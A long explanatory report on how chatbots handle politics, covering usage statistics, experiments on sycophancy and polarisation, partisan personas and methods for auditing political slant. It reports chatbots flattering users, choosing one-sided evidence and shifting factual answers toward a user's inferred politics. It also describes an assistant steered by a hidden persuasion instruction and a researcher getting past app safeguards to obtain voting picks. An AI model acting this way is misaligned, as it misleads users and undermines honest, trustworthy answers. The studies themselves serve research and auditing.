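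*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems, used a narrower definition, counting only conversations mainly about politics, public records or elections. In April and May 2026, these made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude. Politics ranked 66th among 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% produced advice or a recommendation.

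Elections raise these shares. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 10% touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in contests that get little attention, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Many voters know almost nothing about these contests, so they have fewer existing opinions for a slanted answer to overcome.

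The highest share of political requests comes from Grok on X. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) draws on a random sample of 169,137 public requests to Grok and its replies from March to May 2025. An AI model assigned each one or more topics, and 38% involved politics.

| Chatbot and period | What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, April–May 2026 | Mainly about politics, public records or elections | about 0.5% |
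| Claude, late September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, late September 2026 | Any mention of politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | more than 5% |
| Claude, Election Day 2026 | Any mention of politics | about 10% |
| The UBI experiment's assistant, August–September 2026 | The midterm elections | 0.74% |
| Grok on X, March–May 2025 | Politics, alone or with other topics | 38% |

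The setting probably explains much of the gap between Grok and Claude. Four-fifths of the requests to Grok were replies in existing threads, where people were often already arguing about the news. The sample doesn't include requests made in Grok's own app, such as for help with a spreadsheet. Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of the users invoked Grok just once. That must overstate the true share, because a random sample of requests will often contain just one of the several that a person made.

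In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey, says this was 15% of chatbot users. Adults under 50 were nearly three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots this way.

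Of the people who used chatbots this way, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% asked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. So that last group made up about 3% of all adults, or 6% of chatbot users.

That seems inconsistent with Anthropic's figure of one conversation in 10,000. If users had about 65 conversations in eight weeks, as in the UBI experiment, that figure implies that fewer than 1% of them would ask for a voting recommendation in that time. Part of the difference is wording, because asking how to choose is broader than asking whom to vote for. Pew's survey also took place closer to the election, and most of its respondents would have used ChatGPT, not Claude. People may also exaggerate this use, as they do with watching the news.

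Exaggeration is a more likely problem in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in March. In the survey, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, leaving 44% who did at least sometimes. A month earlier, Pew had found that only 49% of adults used chatbots at all. Unless about nine in ten chatbot users ask about politics, Verasight's respondents either used AI more than adults in general or overstated their use. Even so, 63% were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats.

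Anthropic reported that election talk made up under 1% of conversations with Claude in the run-up to the 2024 election, and the figure for late September 2026 is also under 1%. But far more people now use chatbots, so the same share represents many more conversations. There is no published count for Arya or Truth Search.

### How far the result applies to branded assistants

Like the shorter experiments, this one tested an assistant that was more like a popular assistant with an undisclosed slant than like Arya. It had no political brand, argued against its users' views and had an agenda on only one subject.

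A branded assistant may attract people who want to talk about politics, which would give it more chances to persuade them. Someone who has 65 conversations in eight weeks would touch on politics in about four of them at the rate of Claude's users, and in about 25 at the rate of requests to Grok on X. But more chances alone would not add much. If the assistant had reached every participant with the same sort of remark, the average effect would have risen from 0.034 to about 0.07 SD. A larger effect would require each conversation to be more persuasive or the effects of many conversations to add up.

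Each conversation could well be more persuasive. A person who asks Arya whether immigration lowers wages will read the whole answer because they want to know. That is closer to the social media pilot, where people were already discussing the subject, than to a political remark in the middle of a conversation about budgeting. But the pilot's participants were paid to discuss social media, whereas people who seek out political conversations tend to follow politics closely, and their views are harder to change.

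Most Americans already have an opinion on immigration and abortion, so Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect on these issues than on UBI. Few conversations on their platform were about either subject. Immigration accounted for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%, compared with 4.5% for everyday money and work. If a user's 25 political conversations cover 20 different issues, no single issue gets much attention. The conversations might still add up to a general sense that one party is more sensible, but an experiment with three questions about UBI could not have detected that.

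Arya's brand may also lead supporters to trust it more than the participants trusted the researchers' assistant. In the UBI experiment, views moved by 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the assistant before the hidden instruction began and by 0.021 SD among the others. This difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

A political brand also lets an operator promote its views more openly with less risk of losing users. The hidden instruction had to be restrained because users might have left if they had noticed it. A conservative who picked Arya for its politics is unlikely to complain when it criticises a Democrat, so Gab can have it do so often and at length. Gab can also train the model or select its sources, whereas the researchers used only the system prompt. For these reasons, a branded assistant could have an effect larger than 0.034 SD.

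The most important difference is that a branded assistant mostly agrees with its users, which leaves less room to change their minds. In the UBI experiment, the researchers told the assistant to argue against each participant's existing opinion, so the experiment cannot show how eight weeks of agreement would have affected participants' views.

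## Whether agreeable chatbots make the convinced more extreme

An assistant could make a conservative's views more extreme even if he already agrees with it. It might give him new arguments for less immigration, or make him surer of the ones he knew. If he used to discuss politics with a sceptical sister and now asks the assistant instead, he also stops hearing her counterarguments. If liberals have the same experience with a liberal assistant, the two groups move further apart without anyone changing sides.

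In 2007 the communication researcher Michael Slater proposed the reinforcing spirals model to describe how this could build up over time. People's views guide their choice of sources, the sources strengthen those views, and the stronger views guide the next choice. Martin and Yurukoglu's model of Fox viewers contains a loop of this kind. Such loops differ from the one in which audiences retrain the chatbots themselves. Slater expected most spirals to maintain people's views rather than make them ever more extreme, because friends, work and other media usually counteract the effect. He saw more danger in closed groups that shut out those influences.

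How far a spiral moves someone depends on how much of each shift carries over into the next. Suppose an assistant moves someone 2 points on a 100-point scale in the first month, and his firmer views make him use it more. If each month adds half as much as the month before, he eventually ends up 4 points from where he started, but if each month adds 90% as much, he ends up 20 points away. An experiment with one short conversation can measure the initial shift but not how much of it carries over.

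### How selected evidence raises confidence

An agreeable chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, as a bias in the selection of evidence people see.

A hypothetical user is 70% sure that a policy works, and his chatbot shows him three studies that support it. Each result is twice as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. If the chatbot picked the studies at random, he should be 95% sure. But if it would have found three supportive studies whether or not the policy worked, they give him no reason to be more confident, and he should still be 70% sure.

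Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle in which people try to find the rule behind a number sequence. Among 105 people who worked with an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by 0.24 SD between the first round and the third. The chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted their guesses. Another group received random sequences that obeyed the true rule, so they saw numbers that contradicted their expectations.

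The man in the example could protect himself by allowing for the chatbot's habit of agreeing. In the theoretical paper *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, people who expect this habit can filter it out, but they still learn less because the AI's answers depend less on the facts. People who underestimate it mistake agreement for information. Whether agreeable chatbots polarise people therefore depends partly on how many users allow for the habit.

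### Chatbots told to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct political test, with three experiments on 3,285 Americans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate their views on gun control, another's to question them, and a third's had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

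The agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. If liberals and conservatives each moved 2.68 points further toward their own side, the gap between them would grow by about 5 points out of 100. The effect is modest, but it came from one brief conversation about an issue on which most Americans already had an opinion.

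The second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people, separated flattery from facts by having some of the chatbots agree or disagree without offering facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up more extreme than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When they didn't, there was no difference. One-sided facts made people more extreme, although validation did make the conversations more enjoyable. A political persona that changes which facts a chatbot presents could therefore make users more extreme without flattering them.

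People preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to use them. They also considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This makes it less likely that users will correct for the agreeable chatbots' bias, since they can't correct for a bias they haven't noticed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a similar pattern in personal quarrels. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Across all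 three experiments (2,405 participants), people often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair".

These effects are larger than the political ones, but the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they combine the effect of agreement with the effect of disapproval. The researchers had tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval. Someone's view of a quarrel with a friend is also probably easier to shift than their opinion on abortion, partly because the chatbot is given only one side of the quarrel. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

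Agreement might also weaken the influences that normally stop a spiral. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that effect after repeated use of such chatbots. When participants could choose among response styles, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. The research concerned personal problems. Someone who finds his sister more tiring after three weeks of using a flattering chatbot may also talk to her less about immigration, but nobody has tested that.

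### How far ordinary chatbots bend toward the user

Rathje and Cheng's chatbots were instructed to agree, so their results apply to ordinary use only if real products behave similarly. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with five simulated users, all played by another AI model, DeepSeek. They ranged from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each argued about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, without stating its ideology outright. The researchers repeated each combination 100 times.

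*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the simulated user's initial view in 60 to 90% of the conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different simulated users and sometimes encouraged them to act on their views. The simulated users seldom moved toward the chatbot's view. Confrontational ones almost never did, and the chatbots agreed with them the most.

After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a flat no to more than 85% of the liberal and centrist characters but to about 60 to 70% of the most conservative ones. With the rest, it tended to acknowledge "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. Grok gave a flat no to about 75% of liberal characters and 65% of the most conservative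 ones, a smaller drop than ChatGPT's. Both chatbots gave nearly every character the same answer on whether vaccines do more harm than good and what causes global warming.

So the chatbots changed their tone and emphasis a good deal, but changed their facts only where they could hedge. The 60 to 90% range comes from simulated users who were told to win the chatbot over and who expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as a ceiling. Research at Penn State supports that caution, finding that models mirrored a user's politics more when they could accurately infer those politics from the conversation.

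Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project came closer to ordinary use by testing ChatGPT through people's own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without access to the memory setting.

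With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, about the same as one answer in twelve shifting by one point on the judges' scale. The answers differed in what they emphasised, but not in their sources or tone. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 replies to questions about how to vote.

The figure measures slant in the answers, not change in users' opinions, which would presumably be much smaller. It is preliminary and could understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often access a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The questions came from political scientists and were worded neutrally, whereas someone who asks "Why are the Democrats letting this happen?" gives the chatbot a stronger hint than anything in its memory. The simulated users gave hints like that in every message.

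### What ordinary chatbots do to people's views

Rathje and colleagues had expected the chatbot without special instructions to make people more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot can bring people's views closer together even while taking their side.

In the experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic version, or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chat.

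Extra sycophancy weakened this effect, but the two sides still ended up no further apart than people who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people's decisions further apart.

Their explanation is that a slanted answer can still contain information the user lacked, and that people who are used to flattery discount it. Decisions converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. These results fit Rathje's third experiment better than they first appear to, because in both studies the facts a chatbot supplied seem to have mattered more than how agreeable it was.

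The two studies also seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Rathje's participants preferred an agreeable chatbot to one that challenged them, but Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Probably most people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their study to 102 other models. The ordinary chatbot's sycophancy was about average, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

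Someone deciding how much to give to a stranger, though, formed his leaning a minute earlier and has no party to defend. On abortion or gun control, it is more accurate to say that ordinary chatbots have no clear effect in either direction than that they make views converge.

A chatbot can moderate political views if its operator wants it to. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had GPT-4o nudge people toward the middle of a seven-point scale on American support for Ukraine. Among 811 participants, polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower than with a control chatbot, and a difference was still detectable a month later. But Walter had told the control chatbot to make people "feel validated in their opinions" and leave more confident, so some of the 20-point difference could come from its agreement making the control group more extreme.

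His second experiment, on immigration, tested a chatbot, a human with a cash incentive and a page of written arguments. Each reduced polarisation by about 10 points. These were before-and-after changes, so some of the movement might have happened anyway. People found the chatbot more enjoyable, but it moved them no further than the text did, which suggests that the effect came from the arguments. Neither experiment much improved people's feelings toward the other side. A chatbot that speaks as an ordinary member of the opposing party may improve them more, as *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* suggests.

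The claim that the main chatbots already make their users more moderate comes from Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis of March 2026, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. It found that Grok pulled conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them toward the centre-left. Hardliners on both sides start further from the centre than that, so all four chatbots nudged them toward it, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

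The users in this analysis were simulated. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, they discussed 61 topics from an American election survey with each chatbot, and half of them had a political profile based on real people. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that the analysis then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the user's original opinion and 20% on the chatbot's answer. A user at 9 on a ten-point scale who gets an answer at 6 therefore moves to 8.4. Users could become more extreme only if the chatbot's answer was more extreme than their own opinion. Rosen-Birch adds that in the persuasion study cited to support the 20% weight, the chatbots had been instructed to change people's minds.

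This criticism leaves only the finding that the chatbots' answers to hardliners were usually more moderate than the hardliners themselves. That is compatible with *AI Pandering*, because a chatbot can concede a lot to a populist activist and still sound more moderate than he does.

### What a political persona adds

If ordinary chatbots flatter people of every political outlook, a conservative might get the same reinforcement from ChatGPT as from Arya. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) examined how an operator's persona combines with this flattery. They showed models short news items on 450 political dilemmas and asked for comment. The prompt sometimes gave the user's political identity, such as "Faith and Flag Conservative", sometimes the user's opinion, and sometimes both. A panel of three AI judges scored the answers from −10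 (far left) to +10 (far right).

Of 13 models, some responded more to the user's identity and others to the user's stated opinion. When a model was given both, it usually shifted less than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers then used the system prompt to give five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona substantially changed the model's starting position but had limited effect on how far the user could move it from that position.

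This affects polarisation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a persona moves answers 4 points toward its own side and a user's stated opinion moves answers 3 points toward the user's side.

| Who uses what | Answer a liberal gets | Answer a conservative gets | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both use a neutral assistant | −3 | +3 | 6 |
| Both use a conservative assistant | +1 | +7 | 6 |
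| Each uses an assistant from their own side | −7 | +7 | 14 |

The persona doesn't widen the difference between the answers liberals and conservatives get as long as everyone uses the same assistant. It does when people choose assistants that share their politics, because the persona and the flattery then both shift the answers toward the user's own views. A liberal who uses the conservative assistant gets a more balanced answer than he would from the neutral one. The real figures will vary by model, and Fu and colleagues measured only the answers, not their effect on readers.

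Chatbots that took a participant's own side also moved them further in that direction in Fisher and colleagues' budget task and Lin and colleagues' election experiments. A branded assistant can select facts that favour its side before the user reveals any opinion, whereas a chatbot that only flatters needs some hint of the user's views. So a persona that matches the user's politics probably adds to polarisation, but if Rathje's results are a guide, by at most a few points out of 100 in a single conversation.

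It is less certain that today's politically branded assistants make their users more extreme. An assistant has to be reliably one-sided to reinforce its users' views, but Arya, despite its conservative brand, gave mostly left-leaning arguments in The Washington Post's test. A conservative who trusts Arya because of its brand might hear more opposing arguments from it than from a chatbot that simply agreed with him.

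Comparing Arya's users with people who use no chatbot would mix the effect of its conservative persona with that of ordinary flattery. Comparing Arya with ChatGPT would also mix in differences between the two models. A cleaner experiment would recruit conservatives who say they would choose a conservative assistant and give them all the same model, half with the persona and half without. Within each half, the model would either keep its usual level of agreement or be instructed to raise the best opposing argument. The difference between the two groups with the usual level of agreement would measure the persona's own effect. The experiment would need about 770 people in each group to have an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD.

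To test for a spiral, the researchers would have to add a second month and let everyone choose an assistant for it. Conservatives who had spent the first month with the persona might then pick a conservative assistant more often than those who had used the same model without it. They might also do so just out of habit, so the researchers would need to check whether the people whose views had hardened most were the ones who chose a conservative assistant again.

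## What an audit of political customisation should measure

Audits of a chatbot's politics usually use quizzes written for people, like the two that Brookings gave Arya and Truth Search. Brookings calls such quizzes an imperfect measure and notes that they miss how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation. A single score also can't show how much of the slant the operator added or whether another user would have got the same answers.

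The choice of questions can change an audit's result. *Invisible Coalition Partner* (Barmettler, 2026) found that 66 models leaned centre-left on abstract questionnaires but not on proposals from real Swiss referendums. For some models, the language of the proposals affected the answers more than their political content did. Mistral's model approved 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh.

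The Political Compass Test is also unbalanced. Agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 statements and the left-wing answer to only 20, according to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026). A chatbot that tends to agree with any statement therefore looks more conservative than it is.

### Answers change with the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same two quizzes that Brookings used and more than 1,500 questions from Pew's surveys. Their main comparison used the 500 survey questions on which the parties disagree most. They measured how far each model's answers were from those of real Democrats and Republicans using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to change, and by how many options, to turn one set of answers into the other.

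In some runs, the asker first identified as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. For 30 of the most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Questions on which a model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) | How often the models thought the asker wanted the Democratic option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No introduction | 70–77% | 75% |
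| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

A few words introducing the asker as a Republican shifted all six models from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. Introducing the asker as a Democrat moved the answers about an eighth as far, probably because they already leaned Democratic and had little room to move further.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking. When the asker gave no introduction, the models usually guessed that it was a researcher, pollster or academic who wanted the Democratic answer. The left lean that quizzes find could therefore come partly from models giving the answers they infer the asker wants.

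The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Answers barely changed when the asker claimed to be a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a postal survey, so an ordinary user who doesn't mention politics would probably get left-leaning answers too. Some models may also have read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this was the main cause, because the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right. But that pattern is partly arithmetic, because if all the models end up in roughly the same place, those that started furthest away have moved the most.

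### Whom a chatbot answers

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) instead had users reveal their politics in conversation. His preregistered study used 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. Each user chatted about a topic, gradually revealed an opinion, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if so, scored it. For abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

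| Assistant | Abortion answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average position among the groups of users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 and 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 and 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 and 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 and 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate for all groups |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

An auditor who scored each refusal as a neutral 5 would place several of these assistants near the centre. Gemma would land there because it refused everyone. Claude would too, but it took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or less of its answers to anyone else. Users could not discover this from their own conversations, since they can't see that somebody else got an answer. (Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it lays out both sides without endorsing either, which many people would call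 balanced.)

All six assistants adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so inability to adapt does not explain their restraint on abortion. On climate change, most gave believers and sceptics the same facts. Grok's answers were close to the scientific consensus when users revealed nothing about themselves, but roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics took the sceptical side outright. An auditor who checked Grok's accuracy only as an anonymous user would have missed those answers.

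Timoneda's results don't show the eight-to-one asymmetry that Törnberg and Schimmel found. GPT-5.5 scored 6.8 on abortion when the user had revealed nothing. Its score moved 1.6 points for the most liberal users and 2.0 for the most conservative. The two studies used different models and questions, so the asymmetry may come from using multiple-choice surveys on which models start near the liberal end.

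The AI companies' own tests don't include users. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants, and Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that request opposing positions, but both tests stop after one reply. Brookings adds that outsiders can't tell how the companies developed these tests or whether a model could game them.

### A forced choice in 479 races

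In October 2026 the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. They used the developer interface, left web search on and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The two models named the same candidate in fewer than a tenth of the races.

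Those percentages leave out refusals and minor candidates. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, recalculated them from Convovo's public data. Each model gave 1,437 responses, three for each of 479 races. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. GPT named the Democrat in 75% of all its responses, and Grok named the Republican in 66% of its own.

The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT users experience. Parikh got similar recommendations from the apps only after using prompts that bypassed their safeguards. But an audit of customised assistants should test the developer interface, because operators build on it. A company could make a voting guide with GPT-6.1 Sol, give the model no political instructions except to pick a candidate, and unintentionally recommend Democrats almost everywhere.

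The two models seem to have reached their choices differently. When the researchers turned off web search for 30 races, GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Grok's Republican choices therefore seem to depend on what it searches for and finds. With search on, 39% of its answers cited a conservative Christian voter guide and 23% cited the site of the conservative campaign group Turning Point Action.

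In a larger follow-up without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. But the researchers also listed the candidates' names and parties, so they changed two things at once.

Search results can bias political advice even if nobody chose the sources for their politics. Before Japan's general election in February 2026, five models from three companies mostly told voters with left-leaning views to support the Japanese Communist Party. According to APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, researchers traced this to the information the models could retrieve.

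Convovo also found that every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. This text may only explain how to use the search tool, but an outsider can't rule out that it contains political instructions.

### Measurements that follow the chain of effects

An operator's choices can affect users' beliefs only if they change the assistant's answers, users read those answers, and users accept them. A useful audit would measure as many of these steps as possible and report each separately.

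| What to measure | Test | What the operator would need to share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the persona | Ask the same questions with and without the operator's instructions, source limits and extra training, as several kinds of user | Instructions, list of sources, access to the original model |
| Accuracy and sources | Check facts separately from slant and record which outlets appear | The outlets it allows or blocks |
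| Unprompted politics | Give the assistant ordinary requests and count its political remarks | A sample of typical requests without personal details |
| What users are told | Compare the marketing with the test results, and ask users which way they think the assistant leans | Notices and descriptions shown to users |
| Who the users are | Survey their politics and when they started using the assistant | User numbers and a way to invite a random sample |
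| Change over time | Repeat the tests after every update | Dated copies of instructions and continued access to old models |

An audit should score accuracy separately because it doesn't follow from political slant. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of voting information, rated 89% of GPT-5.5's answers accurate, specific and complete, compared with 66% for Grok 4.3 and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grok and Claude scored similarly although the two brands have opposite political reputations.

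A combined score hides such differences. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a test by the company Forum AI, 90% of four chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved only bias or sources, on which judges can more easily disagree.

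Averages can also hide change over time. Timoneda compared saved Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 conversations from July. With refusals scored as 5, the average position on abortion moved only from 5.1 to 4.7. But Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users had averaged 9.2 when it took a position, while Grok 4.3 gave them answers between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives. Nobody can rerun the Grok 3 conversations, because xAI no longer offers that model.

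Auditors can test models frequently if they start early. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT team that asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily during the 2024 US campaign and collected more than 16 million answers.

### An example with a conservative news assistant

Suppose a publisher launches a conservative news assistant called Beacon. The publisher licenses a general model, instructs it to take a conservative view and restricts its searches to twelve outlets. An auditor asks Beacon 200 questions about policy and 400 about facts, then makes 1,000 ordinary requests about things like recipes and travel. The results below are invented.

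| Version | Average slant (−10 left, +10 right) | Factual answers that were correct | Ordinary requests that got a political remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General model, open search | −2 | 88% | 2 |
| With Beacon's instructions | +4 | 87% | 30 |
| With Beacon's instructions and twelve outlets | +5 | 74% | 31 |

A quiz of the finished product would give a score of +5 but wouldn't show what caused it. Testing the parts shows that the instructions caused most of the shift to the right, while the list of outlets caused nearly all of the increase in errors. The 13-point drop in accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Beacon could keep its conservative outlook and recover most of the lost accuracy by searching a wider range of outlets.

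The auditor then asks the policy questions again, once as a liberal and once as a conservative, and gets averages of +2 and +7. The conservative user's +7 is the sum of −2 from the general model, +7 from the operator and +2 from the user's politics. Without the comparison, critics would probably blame Beacon for the whole +7.

At a rate of 31 unprompted political remarks per 1,000 ordinary requests, a user who has 65 conversations in eight weeks would see about two. That is close to the exposure in the universal basic income experiment, which changed views very little. These remarks are therefore probably a minor concern, and the auditor should pay more attention to what Beacon tells people who ask about the news.

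Finally, the auditor surveys Beacon's users. If 80% are conservatives and nearly all know its outlook, the slant is not hidden. But if Beacon's advertising promises "just the facts" and a third of users think it is neutral, those users are getting an undisclosed slant from a branded product.

### Equal approval and honest disclosure

An auditor who has measured a slant still needs a standard to judge it by. For assistants that aim to be neutral, Stray and colleagues propose maximum equal approval. Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval on each side of an issue, from 0 to 1. The auditor discards any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

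Suppose the two sides' approval rates are 0.50 and 0.50 for a vague answer, 0.68 and 0.64 for a fair summary, and 0.80 and 0.45 for a one-sided argument. The vague answer has no gap, but it is excluded because both sides prefer the summary. Of the remaining two, the summary ranks first because its gap is 0.04, compared with 0.35 for the one-sided argument. Excluding the vague answer prevents a chatbot from scoring well by being equally unhelpful to both sides.

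In the study, answers with one short paragraph for each side met the standard most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average.

Stray and colleagues restricted the test to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon. If an auditor applied equal approval to a factual question, such as who won the 2020 election, a hedged answer might score higher than the correct one.

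Equal approval is also the wrong test for an assistant that promises to take a side. An auditor can instead ask whether the operator discloses the assistant's outlook clearly, whether the description is true, and whether users understand it. Arya's description might not be true, since the assistant gave mostly left-leaning arguments in The Washington Post's test. Disclosure protects users less than it seems to, because it may make supporters more trusting. Accuracy should count under both standards, since disclosing an outlook doesn't excuse factual errors.

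### The argument over openly partisan assistants

Andrew Hall argues in Free Systems that chatbots will adapt to users' politics anyway, so users should choose the outlook themselves. A chatbot that guesses someone's politics from old conversations may give him a one-sided answer that he takes for a neutral one. If he picks "conservative" from a menu, he knows what he is getting and can compare it with another view. Hall built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers partisan ones. He suggests that political groups could help write the personas, which would reduce the risk of caricature. (Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes chatbots.)

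The centuries-long history of openly partisan newspapers seems to support Hall, though Timoneda points out that a newspaper prints one text for all its readers while a chatbot composes a different answer for each. Nobody else sees what Arya tells a particular user, so rivals can't point out its mistakes as they can a newspaper's. That is a good reason to give auditors access, but it doesn't show that operators should be forbidden to offer such products.

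Brookings fears that more conservative alternatives would further divide an already separated audience. Hall also acknowledges that letting users choose among personas could create echo chambers. But ordinary chatbots flatter their users too, and a persona that matches the user's politics probably adds only a few points of polarisation in one conversation. This is a weaker argument about long-term use, because no experiment has followed users of a partisan assistant for a year.

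Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that everybody trusts than a separate trusted source for each hostile group. But they accept that there are good arguments for advocacy AI, and ask only that some widely trusted neutral models exist. Those models might satisfy more partisans than expected. In their study, approval was less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for one that took the reader's side. But the participants were paid to rate single answers from an unnamed model. People who install Arya because they distrust mainstream chatbots may be less willing to compromise.

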